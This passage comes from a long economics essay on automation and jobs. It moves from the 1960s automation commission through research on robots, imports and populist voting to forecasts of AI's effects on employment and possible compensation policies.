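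The commission also recommended a floor under family incomes. It asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury pays families whose income falls below a set level, at an estimated cost of $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. This was surprisingly close to the memorandum's proposal, given how firmly the commission had rejected the memorandum's forecast. The commissioners argued that some people could not work and that the country could now afford to support them.

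Reuther and two other union leaders, supported by Young and another member, complained that the report lacked urgency. Two more members, Philip Sporn from the electricity industry and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, thought it gave technology too little credit.

### What happened to unemployment

| Year | Average unemployment | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | Recession ends; Kennedy sends Congress his training bill |
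| 1962 | 5.5% | Manpower Development and Training Act |
| 1963 | 5.7% | Kennedy proposes a tax cut |
| 1964 | 5.2% | Tax cut; "The Triple Revolution"; Congress creates the commission |
| 1965 | 4.5% | Boom continues; large American ground forces go to Vietnam |
| 1966 | 3.8% | Commission reports |

The commission acknowledged that the Vietnam War was helping to push unemployment down. The war raised government spending, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labour force. But unemployment had already dropped to about 4.5% by the summer of 1965, before most of the extra war spending, so the war explains the later part of the fall better than the earlier part.

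### Was the alarm wasted?

The memorandum was wrong about total employment. It predicted that private industry would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. The commission, using projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, expected total employment to grow from 70.4 million in 1964 to 88.7 million in 1975, and it reached about 86 million. Unemployment was 8.5% in 1975, far above the projected 3%, but this followed an oil shock and a deep recession, not a leap in automation.

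Demand was only part of the reason. The signers quoted the Secretary of Labor's estimate that new machines had skills equal to a high-school diploma, and they expected automation to spread rapidly through services. The machines of 1964 could follow a programme to cut metal or add up a payroll, but they could not teach a class or nurse a patient. People spent much of their extra money on work that only other people could do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected state and local government jobs to grow by 69% by 1975, compared with 14% for manufacturing jobs.

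The false forecast could also have done harm by persuading the president to give up on full employment just as it was coming within reach. The memorandum's signers called promises of jobs a "cruel and dangerous hoax" on Black and white workers with little education, but within two years these workers were among those gaining most from the boom.

But the national average did not show the very large job losses in farming and mining. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many who left were Black southerners with poor schooling, who reached the cities as semi-skilled factory jobs were disappearing. The commission wrote that too many of them had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. It also called Appalachia, the mountain region that lost many mining jobs, evidence of the country's failure. In 1966, nonwhite unemployment was still 7.3%,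 higher than the national rate that had caused alarm in 1961.

In *The Negro and Cybernation*, Boggs (1966) wrote that Black workers had always been left with the jobs white workers did not want. The commission's projections gave his concern some support. If nonwhite workers kept their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. Even if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times the national rate.

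Cybernation had little to do with most of these losses, so they do not support the memorandum's forecast. Mechanical cotton pickers, combine harvesters and chemicals replaced farm workers, and discrimination kept many of the people who left from getting better work. But the losses are a strong argument that the country had something to prepare for. The people who worried about automation were right that many workers needed help, although they also expected that nearly everyone soon would, which did not happen.

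### What the scare left behind

Federal job training outlasted the automation scare and is still part of American policy. In the 1970s Congress also paid for public service jobs, which employed about 700,000 people at their peak in 1978. The government tested an income floor in trials of a negative income tax starting in 1968, and President Richard Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children in 1969, but the Senate never passed his plan. In 1975 Congress instead created a tax credit for low-paid parents. Only people with earnings could claim it, so it strengthened the link between jobs and income that the signers had thought was breaking. The automation scare was one source of these policies, along with the civil rights movement and Johnson's war on poverty.

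Later economists often cite the 1960s as a warning against predicting mass unemployment from new machines. In 2014, when worries about robots had returned, the economist Timothy Taylor noted on his blog, Conversable Economist, that unemployment had already fallen to about 5% when Johnson signed the law creating the commission. The slump of 1961 was largely over by then, though people were still arguing about it.

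The lesson for forecasters is to ask what displaced workers could do next and whether anyone will pay them to do it, as well as which tasks a machine can take over. The failed forecast supports this lesson much better than it supports the idea that machines could never cause lasting mass unemployment, which the commission did not claim. The commission looked only ten years ahead, and its remedy of extra spending works only if employers who want more output have to hire more people. That was true in 1965, when employers were hiring workers who had never finished high school. If machines could also do the jobs displaced workers would move into, and more cheaply than people, extra spending would mostly lead employers to buy more machines.

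## Robots, imports and votes since 1990

Unlike most of the Luddites, the factory workers who have lost ground since 1990 can vote. In the United States and western Europe, manufacturers installed industrial robots, and shops and factories bought far more goods from China. Both changes made many people better off but put others out of work, mostly people without a degree. Over the same period, nationalist and radical-right parties gained support in Europe, and Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016.

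Economic gains in the United States were also no longer shared as widely as in the 1960s. Between 1979 and 2013, productivity rose by 64.9%, while hourly pay for four-fifths of the workforce rose by 8.2%, according to figures cited in *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018).

Such losses could affect an election in several ways. A man who loses his job at a car plant might stop voting, vote against whoever is in office, support a left-wing party that offers better benefits, or support a nationalist party that promises to bring the plant back. To show that machines or imports changed politics, researchers have to find out who was exposed to them and which parties gained as a result.

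### Measuring exposure to robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts robots by country and industry but not by town. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo got around this by combining the national counts with the mix of jobs in each region:

exposure of a region = sum over all industries of (the industry's share of the region's jobs × the national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

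Suppose 20% of a region's jobs are in car-making, carmakers nationally have added 10 robots per thousand workers, and no other industry has added any. The region's exposure is 0.20 × 10 = 2. A region with 5% of its jobs in car-making would have an exposure of 0.5.

The score is a prediction, so two regions with the same mix of jobs get the same score even if only one of them bought any robots. This is partly deliberate, because a local factory's decision to automate may depend on strikes or the local economy, which also affect votes, and the national figure is mostly free of such influences. But car-making uses more robots than any other industry, so anything else unusual about car-making regions can look like an effect of robots. The count also leaves out software, which replaced clerks and bookkeepers.

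### The 2016 presidential election

Frey and colleagues calculated exposure between 2011 and 2015 for 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. They compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. Each additional unit of exposure was associated with a gain for Trump that was 2.0 percentage points larger. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure therefore swung towards him by about 1.3 points more than one at the 25th.

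Exposed counties also had fewer graduates and higher unemployment. When Frey and colleagues allowed for these and for race, age, manufacturing jobs, offshoring and Chinese imports, the gain per unit fell to 1.2 points. When they compared only counties within the same state, it fell to 0.5 points.

Exposed counties might still have been turning Republican for some reason the data did not cover. Frey and colleagues therefore used an instrument, meaning an outside influence on exposure, like soil in the study of threshing machines. Their instrument was each area's mix of jobs in 1980, long before most of the robots arrived. With all the controls in place, their estimate was 1.3 points per unit of exposure.

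The 1980 figures reflect an area's industrial history, even though they cannot reflect later events such as a plant closure in 2012. Counties that made cars in 1980 have since had decades of closures and shrinking unions, which could have affected their vote in 2016 even without any new robots. Using 2012 as the starting year is also a problem. Democrats may have done unusually well in car-making counties that year, when Barack Obama campaigned on his rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, and then fallen back. Leaving out the most exposed 5% of counties made almost no difference to the simpler estimates, which is some reassurance.

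Frey and colleagues also tried an instrument based on robot adoption in ten European countries, which should reflect technical progress rather than American conditions. With all the controls, it barely predicted American exposure. The estimate was 6.8 points per unit with a standard error of 5.9, which is compatible with no effect.

They then used the estimate of 1.3 to calculate how the election would have gone if exposure had risen less. The table shows Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton in percentage points, with a minus sign where she would have won.

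| | Actual result | Exposure 10% lower | 75% lower | 95% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes (270 to win) | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

The claim that robots decided the 2016 election depends on Pennsylvania, which would have switched by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the true effect were slightly smaller, Trump would still have won. With the within-state estimate of 0.5, only Michigan would have switched, even with almost no new robots. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, so many things could have decided the result. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed, but factories without robots might have lost more business to foreign competitors.

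The evidence that exposed counties swung further towards Trump is fairly good. The evidence that robots made him president is weak.

### Radical-right voting in Europe

European data cover many countries and elections, so they depend less on the circumstances of a single year. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers 83 elections in 14 western European countries from the early 1990s to 2016, and measures exposure to robots in 192 regions with nearly the same formula. It uses robot installations in the same industries in the other countries as an instrument for each country's own. If robots become cheaper and better, French and Italian carmakers will both buy more of them, and the French purchases should be unrelated to local politics in Turin. The instrument would fail if something else, such as a Europe-wide slump in car sales, affected both robot purchases and votes.

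Anelli and colleagues found that radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote in regions where exposure was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical distance from the average. These parties' average share was only 5.7%. The researchers compared regions within the same country and election, so a national scandal or an unpopular government cannot explain the difference.

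They also wanted to know which people within a region changed their votes. A person's current job is a poor guide. If a robot replaces a car worker and he becomes a janitor in a fast-food restaurant, he now has a job that robots do not threaten, and a measure based on it would miss him. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated what work someone of his age, sex, education and region would probably have done in the early 1990s:

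individual exposure = percentage rise in the country's robots × sum over all occupations of (the person's probability of working in the occupation × how easily machines could do it)

Among about 98,000 voters in the European Social Survey, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. Rating occupations by workers' own views of new technology instead gave an increase of 1.3 points.

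Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, repeated the individual analysis for 13 countries. According to a summary from Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, support for the radical right differed by 3.5 percentage points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure to robots. Average support in the sample was around 5%.

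The main difficulty is that the individual score is built from age, sex and education. Men with little schooling may vote for the radical right because of their views on immigration or authority, which would make robots look more important than they are. In the 2019 paper, Anelli and colleagues added controls for social class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, and the estimate fell by about a quarter. The 2021 result also held after controlling for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status. But surveys measure such attitudes imperfectly, and economic loss may cause some of them, so the controls could correct too little or too much. The regional estimates do not use anyone's education and point in the same direction, which I think is the better reason to believe the finding. Leaving out workers in the car industry did not change the individual results.

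### Chinese imports and American polarisation

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured how exposed different parts of the United States were to this growth. Their formula is similar to the one for robots, but uses the growth of Chinese imports in each industry's market instead of the growth in robots.

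American imports also depend on conditions in the United States. If Americans buy more furniture, for example, imports and local furniture jobs may both grow. The study therefore used Chinese sales to other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth that came from China's rising capacity to export. The results would be misleading if manufacturers in the United States and these other countries were declining in the same industries for another reason, such as a new technology.

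Autor and colleagues found political changes beyond the presidential vote. Between 2004 and 2016, people in more exposed areas increasingly watched Fox News, a conservative television channel. Campaign donations from the left and the right grew there, but donations from moderates did not. From 2010 on, exposed districts were more likely to elect Republicans to Congress, and the most conservative candidates gained most.

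This happened even though the Republican share of the congressional vote hardly rose and in some years fell. Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few votes can change the winner, while Democrats gained them in uncompetitive ones. In presidential elections, where every county chooses between the same candidates, exposed counties moved towards the Republicans.

The response also differed with an area's racial makeup. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those with a Hispanic or non-white majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data this way makes false positives more likely, and they call their overall evidence strong but not definitive.

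They correctly argue that a general drift to the right cannot explain gains at both extremes, but Americans were also dividing along racial lines nationwide. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of non-Hispanic whites with conservative views rose from 22% in 2004 to 35% in 2015, while the share of other Americans with liberal views rose from 37% to 44%. If this division happened to grow fastest in places that competed with China, the researchers could have mistaken it for an effect of trade.

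### Income, status, place and blame

The simplest explanation for these votes is lost income. In America, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot in a commuting zone eliminated about six jobs there. Job losses in Europe are less clear. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* cites an estimate that each robot in Germany removed about two manufacturing jobs, but that service firms created enough jobs to offset the loss. It also cites a study in which one more robot per thousand workers lowered employment rates across European regions by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. *Does robotization affect job quality?* reports no significant effect of robots on regional employment between 1995 and 2005.

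If Europe as a whole lost few jobs to robots, unemployment can explain only part of the radical right's gains. But people may still have ended up in worse jobs. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract, more often considered their pay inappropriate, and thought they were more likely to become unemployed within a year.

In the European data, the left as a whole did not gain votes, and its mainstream, pro-trade parties lost them. Lost income should have helped the left, since left-wing parties usually promise more generous benefits and workers in jobs at risk of automation say they want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that the mainstream left parties had moved towards the centre and that governments short of money could not make believable promises. Piero Stanig, one of the three researchers, told PsyPost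 that he suspected the decline of trade unions, which had long connected factory workers with the left, was also to blame, but he was still collecting the data to test this.

Lost status explains the turn to the right better than hardship does. A former machinist who now drives a van may earn enough to live on but feel less respected. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that less-educated men rated their own social standing lower in 2014 than their counterparts had in the late 1980s, and that people who felt low in status were more likely to support the radical right. According to research summarised by IFOW, a British institute that studies work, radical-right parties appeal mainly to people who are getting by but fear decline, while people already in hardship tend to lose interest in politics. Status is probably not the whole explanation, because Brookings interprets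 the 2021 European results as evidence that losing economic standing matters too.

A factory closure can also hurt a whole area, including people who never worked there, because house prices and tax revenue fall. This explanation fits Chinese imports better than robots. Italo Colantone, another of the three European researchers, points out that imports ruined entire industrial districts, whereas the firms that buy robots tend to be successful. Local decline also fits the individual data on robots poorly. When Anelli and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between regions, their estimate of the effect on radical-right voting fell by only about 7%.

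Gallego and Kurer (2022), reviewing research on technology and politics, suggest that voters may blame the wrong cause for economic change. This could explain why people angry about robots would vote for politicians who talk about foreigners. In 2016, Trump hardly mentioned technology but promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, many of which machines had taken over. Two experiments described by Anelli and colleagues support the idea that people misplace the blame. In one, participants deciding whom to lay off chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. In the other, people favoured protection from imports even when technology or weak demand had caused the job losses.

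Still, many people knew that machines were affecting jobs. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35% gave technology as a reason and 32% gave jobs moving overseas. The lack of a candidate who talked about technology may have been a bigger problem than a lack of information.

A candidate who promised to protect workers from automation might not have gained much. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Borwein and co-authors that automation and AI do not increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers in the way that offshoring does. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters in robot-exposed areas were knowingly asking for protection from machines.

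Robots could have helped Trump and the European radical right even if voters didn't blame robots for lost jobs. When a company moves a factory to Mexico, a politician can blame the company, the trade agreement or Mexico, but it is harder to campaign against a welding robot. These politicians could therefore have gained votes from the effects of robots by talking about something else. Alternatively, robots may move few votes, and the measures of exposure to robots may reflect some other feature of industrial regions and less educated men. The layoff experiment makes me lean towards the first explanation, that voters blamed the wrong cause, though it measured choices about layoffs, not votes.

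### Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance

If economic loss pushes people towards the political extremes, Brookings argues that compensating them with welfare and retraining could keep some from moving that way. The United States has tried a version of such compensation since 1962 through a federal programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance.

After a layoff, workers, their union or their employer could petition the Department of Labor. If officials agreed that imports or moving work abroad had contributed to the layoff, the workers could get retraining and extra months of income support. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive part of their lost wages for a limited time. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and the department stopped accepting new groups of workers.

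Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people whom Chinese imports harmed. "The China Syndrome" (2013) estimated that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government payments in an area by about $58 per person. Only about 23 cents of this came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, far less than from disability benefits, and most came from programmes that were not designed for trade.

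The evidence on earnings is mixed. An official evaluation published in 2012 compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were earning about $3,300 a year less four years later. But people who joined the programme may already have had worse prospects. Cases went to investigators more or less by chance, and some investigators approved more petitions than others, so luck partly determined who got help. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this to make a better comparison. He found that workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

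The political scientist Yotam Margalit studied whether the programme affected votes. In the 2004 presidential election, George W. Bush lost more support where workers had lost jobs to foreign competition than where they had lost them for other reasons. The loss of support was smaller where officials had approved more of the affected workers for help. Compensation may therefore soften the reaction, but the areas with more approvals may have differed in other ways. Voting against a sitting president also differs from turning to the radical right.

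Governments may find it easier to fund compensation for automation than for import competition because firms that adopt robots generate income that could pay for it, as Colantone notes. But Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Americans could apply for if their jobs went to China, did not cover automation. Workers replaced by robots had to rely on ordinary unemployment insurance and general training schemes.

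## Partial automation: heavy losses for some before large gains for all

Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people who lost work to Chinese imports, although the trade made the country as a whole richer. AI could cause the same problem on a larger scale by taking over much of the work in some occupations years before it makes most people noticeably better off. In a 2026 essay, Molly Kinder, a Brookings Institution researcher who studies work, calls those years the "messy middle" and complains that almost nobody is planning for them.

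### Kinder's messy middle

Kinder describes three "realities". In Reality 1, the present, headlines about AI and jobs are everywhere, but the labour market as a whole looks mostly normal. In Reality 2, the messy middle, AI eliminates many well-paid office jobs while most other work still needs people. In Reality 3, AI and robots can do essentially everything people do, and the main economic question is how to share the surplus. Kinder argues against a view she associates with Silicon Valley, that it is too early to respond to Reality 1 and that a universal income will take care of Reality 3.

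Kinder doubts that Reality 3 will arrive within ten years. She points to airports, where someone has to calm passengers when an airline cancels a flight, push wheelchairs and unblock toilets. Work at a computer is easier to automate. A law firm might keep its partners but hire far fewer of the junior lawyers who review documents and do research. The partners would earn more, but people who would have succeeded them would never get a first job. Kinder accepts that cheaper legal work could bring in enough new business to save these jobs, but she doesn't think anyone should rely on that.

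Kinder's political argument starts from the decline of American manufacturing. By her calculation, about eight million factory jobs disappeared over three decades, while the economy added more than five times as many jobs. The losses still fed populist politics. Professionals are more numerous than factory workers were, have more to lose, and live among lawmakers. If the government handles their losses badly, she expects protectionism, crackdowns on AI and lasting distrust, so the country might never reach a good version of Reality 3.

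The evidence on robots and imports supports the link between concentrated losses and votes, but it doesn't show that lawyers and consultants would react as car workers did. Kinder acknowledges that the data do not yet show widespread displacement of professionals. Even the two people whose stories she tells, a former foreign-aid official and a semiconductor engineer who now drives for Uber, did not lose their jobs to AI.

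### Other intermediate futures

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) that researchers were neglecting the medium term. One camp studied AI that already existed or that engineers clearly knew how to build, and another studied AI with human-level general intelligence. Baum defined medium-term AI as everything in between. He proposed that both camps had reason to care about it, because problems such as autonomous weapons would continue into that period and people would design human-level AI during it. He conceded that it might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for one camp and too unimportant for the other.

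Because Baum's definition is about what machines can do and Kinder's is about what has happened to jobs, a country could have human-level AI and still be in the messy middle if its companies had not finished adopting it.

In *The future of AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Two are intermediate. In "Plateau", progress stalls in 2026 because developers run short of good training data and investment. In one ending, most people have time to adapt, and in the other, criminals use freely available models for waves of cyberattacks. In "Big AI", a few American companies control AI agents that are very capable but still need supervision. In one ending, freelancers and small businesses flourish while many office workers struggle. In the other, American growth rises by a percentage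 point, but unemployment also rises, and shareholders, executives and AI specialists take most of the gains.

In *A Medium Scenario*, Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) imagine AI that never matches the cleverest few per cent of people. By spring 2027 it can do most office jobs, and by the end of 2028 humanoid robots can do nearly all manual ones. A quarter of the workforce is unemployed by the end of 2029, though nobody starves. Most people end up spending their days on AI-generated entertainment.

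Events have already differed from these scenarios. In "A Medium Scenario", hiring for new knowledge work falls by more than two-thirds by autumn 2026. In reality, American entry-level job postings of all kinds were down only 7.5% on the year in May 2026, according to figures from the job site Indeed in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). The plateau had not arrived either, since AI made rapid gains on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles between March and September. The scenarios are less useful as forecasts than as illustrations of how similar technology could have different effects, depending on who controls it and what governments do.

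### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports numerical forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

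They asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and outperform any freelance programmer or paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario covers only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, so respondents had to judge for themselves how fast businesses would adopt it. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows their median forecasts.

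| | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | About 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of national output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

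The other groups expected faster growth in 2050 under rapid progress: 4.0% for the superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for the AI experts. Part of the fall in labour-force participation would happen anyway as the population ages. By comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. There is also a lot of uncertainty around the median. Pooling the economists' individual forecasts gives about a 14% chance that participation would drop below 45% by 2050 if progress was rapid.

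A loss of 10 million jobs in an economy growing about as fast as it did after the Second World War looks much like a messy middle, but the economists disagreed with Kinder about who would lose. Under rapid progress, they expected white-collar jobs to stay at about a fifth of the labour force and blue-collar jobs to fall from 13% to 8% by 2050. The AI experts and superforecasters were closer to Kinder and expected the white-collar share to shrink to 18% and 16% respectively. This disagreement would make it hard for a government to choose which workers to prepare.

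### A minority of losers

An invented example shows why help for the losers can be affordable and still fail to pass. Suppose 100 workers produce 10,000 a year between them and earn 100 each. AI raises total output by 500, but six of the workers lose 40 each:

loss of the six = 6 × 40 = 240

gain of the other 94 = 500 + 240 = 740

share of that gain needed for full compensation = 240 ÷ 740 ≈ 32%

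The 94 could compensate the six in full and still be better off by 500 in total, or a little over 5 each. But compensation would take about a third of their gain and only six voters need it, so the 94 will refuse if they vote according to their own incomes.

They might agree if the vote came earlier. Before anyone knows who will lose, every worker has a 6% chance of losing 40, and insuring all 100 workers costs 2.4 each. Cautious people would probably pay that. This favors setting up compensation before the losses begin, although people who later turn out to be safe could still vote to abolish it.

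Real voters also care about more than their own incomes. In the Chicago survey, 78.5% of the public supported retraining for displaced workers, paid for by a small payroll tax. A minority can also have a lot of influence, and Kinder expects professionals to have it. But in 2026 most of the well-connected professionals in Kinder's argument were still working. The clearest signs of harm were among people in their early twenties, who vote less than older people and usually cannot claim unemployment insurance if they have never had a job.

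### Losses before tax revenue

In the example, the extra 500 arrives at the same time as the losses. If the six lost their pay before output rose, the others would gain only 240, and fully compensating the six would use up that entire gain. British workers waited decades for their share of the gains from mechanisation during Engels' pause.

The economists in the Chicago survey did not expect the gains to take that long. Growth of 3.3% a year instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 4% larger after five years, just as people were leaving the labour force. By 2050, the country would produce about $11 trillion a year more under rapid progress than in the economists' overall forecast, or more than $1 million a year for each of the 10 million lost jobs. This crude estimate ignores people who keep their jobs at lower pay, but it suggests the country could eventually afford generous compensation.

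Collecting the money would be harder. Governments rely heavily on taxes on wages, and the economists expected workers' share of output to fall by about ten percentage points. Research that Karger and colleagues cite found that tax systems treat machines more favourably than labour, which encourages firms to automate and so shrinks the tax base. Kinder notes that well-paid professionals, whom she expects to lose their jobs, pay a large share of all taxes. She also expects rich people to resist redistribution, since some were already spending heavily to defeat a proposed tax on billionaires in California. So even if the economic gains come as soon as the losses, the tax revenue to pay for those losses may well come later.

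### Young workers and the dispute over causes

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to study employment in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI could do or speed up. After accounting for firm-wide changes, it found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. In August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) put the gap at 19%.

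Employment of these young people fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the rest, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Firms mainly hired fewer of them rather than paying them less. Total employment hardly differed between the more and less exposed jobs.

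In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work is the more likely cause. New employees need supervision and learn by working beside experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to hire people who already know the job. The occupations that suit remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI, such as software development and management consulting, so anyone who measures only exposure to AI could mistake the effect of remote work for that of AI.

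To separate the two, Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, greater exposure to AI and greater exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero. Junior hiring was also weak among lawyers, who can work from home but are less exposed to AI, according to The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026). It held up better among receptionists, who are exposed to AI but work in person.

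The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. The junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the newsletter Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes. Other economists, cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, blame the rise in interest rates that year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding occupations that people can do remotely, so remote work can hardly explain the fall in hiring for the remaining jobs. The pattern also holds after controlling for interest rates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

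They first measured the gap at 13% in 2025, so it has widened as AI has improved. This seems to point to AI as the cause, but a steady shortfall in hiring could also widen the gap. If firms start hiring fewer 22-year-olds and stay at that lower level, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 keeps falling for several years as the larger groups hired earlier turn 26, even if the cause of the shortfall gets no stronger.

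Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers, but it had little connection with whether their employers had adopted AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, according to CBS News' *This is the main reason some college grads are struggling* (2026), though the rate rose only from 3.1% to 3.7%. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among all 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*. These estimates cover different groups, so they can't be added together.

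AI and remote work have probably both reduced the hiring of young people, but nobody can yet say by how much. Lambert and Schindler studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they do not rule out large effects of AI.

The uncertainty would make a compensation scheme hard to run. Under a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI, a graduate who had never been hired would have to show that the reason was AI, and not remote work or interest rates. The best remedy also depends on the cause. If the cause is remote work, firms could do a lot by learning to train people at a distance. A government could avoid the question of cause by helping everyone who is out of work, but this would cost more and give up the careful targeting that Kinder wants.

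### Remedies designed for other futures

Kinder's main objection to a universal income is that the messy middle reverses the pattern of the COVID pandemic. In 2020, office workers could stay at home while nurses, cleaners and delivery drivers kept society running. AI threatens the office workers first, and everyone still needs the cleaners. If the government paid every adult enough to replace a software engineer's salary, few people would clean hospital floors. A much smaller payment would replace little of an engineer's lost income. The semiconductor engineer in Kinder's essay went from about $200,000 a year to between $30,000 and $40,000, so a universal income of $1,000 a month would replace only about 7% of what he lost.

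Kinder makes a strong case against relying on a universal income alone, but she goes too far in concluding that no universal payment could solve the problem. A government could pay everyone a modest sum and insure larger losses separately, and higher wages for hospital cleaners would not obviously be harmful.

Retraining works best when there are similar jobs to move into, and AI may be eliminating those too. Kinder also points out that if thousands of displaced lawyers became plumbers, plumbers' pay would fall. She calls retraining one of the worst-performing labour policies, though the evidence from earlier American programmes is mixed.

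Wage insurance, which made up part of older workers' lost pay under Trade Adjustment Assistance, suits partial automation better. A study by the economists Hyman, Kovak and Leive, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that the insurance shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself. But these workers had lost their jobs to trade, and the insurance could work much less well if AI also took the lower-paid jobs.

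Karger and colleagues also asked which policies people supported, without assuming any particular pace of progress in AI:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers, up to $25,000 a year | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Large federal programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 44.6% |
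| Universal income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, returned to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists and the public both supported help aimed at people who had lost their jobs. They disagreed most about guaranteed jobs, which economists opposed even though they expected them to raise participation more than any other policy. A government that followed the economists would offer retraining without the job guarantee that most voters also wanted. The public's answers should be read with some caution because they came from an online panel of people willing to complete a survey that took about eight hours on average.

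### No single event

During the pandemic, millions of Americans lost their jobs within weeks and Congress sent out cheques almost at once. A slow decline in hiring gives politicians no obvious moment to act. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues make this a central part of their story:

| Date in the scenario | Unemployment | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | Not given | Job-placement programmes in a couple of states |
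| Winter 2026–27 | 6% | No new measure |
| January 2028 | 10% | A $2,000 cheque for every adult |
| May to October 2028 | Rising | Three more cheques before the election |
| February 2029 | 15% | Universal income of $1,000 a month |
| End of 2029 | 25% | No new measure |

They describe 6% unemployment as enough to ruin many lives but not enough to make politicians respond. Kinder expects displaced professionals to get a response much faster. There is some support for her view in American history. Kennedy sent Congress his retraining bill in a year when unemployment averaged 6.7%, though a recession had drawn attention to the problem.

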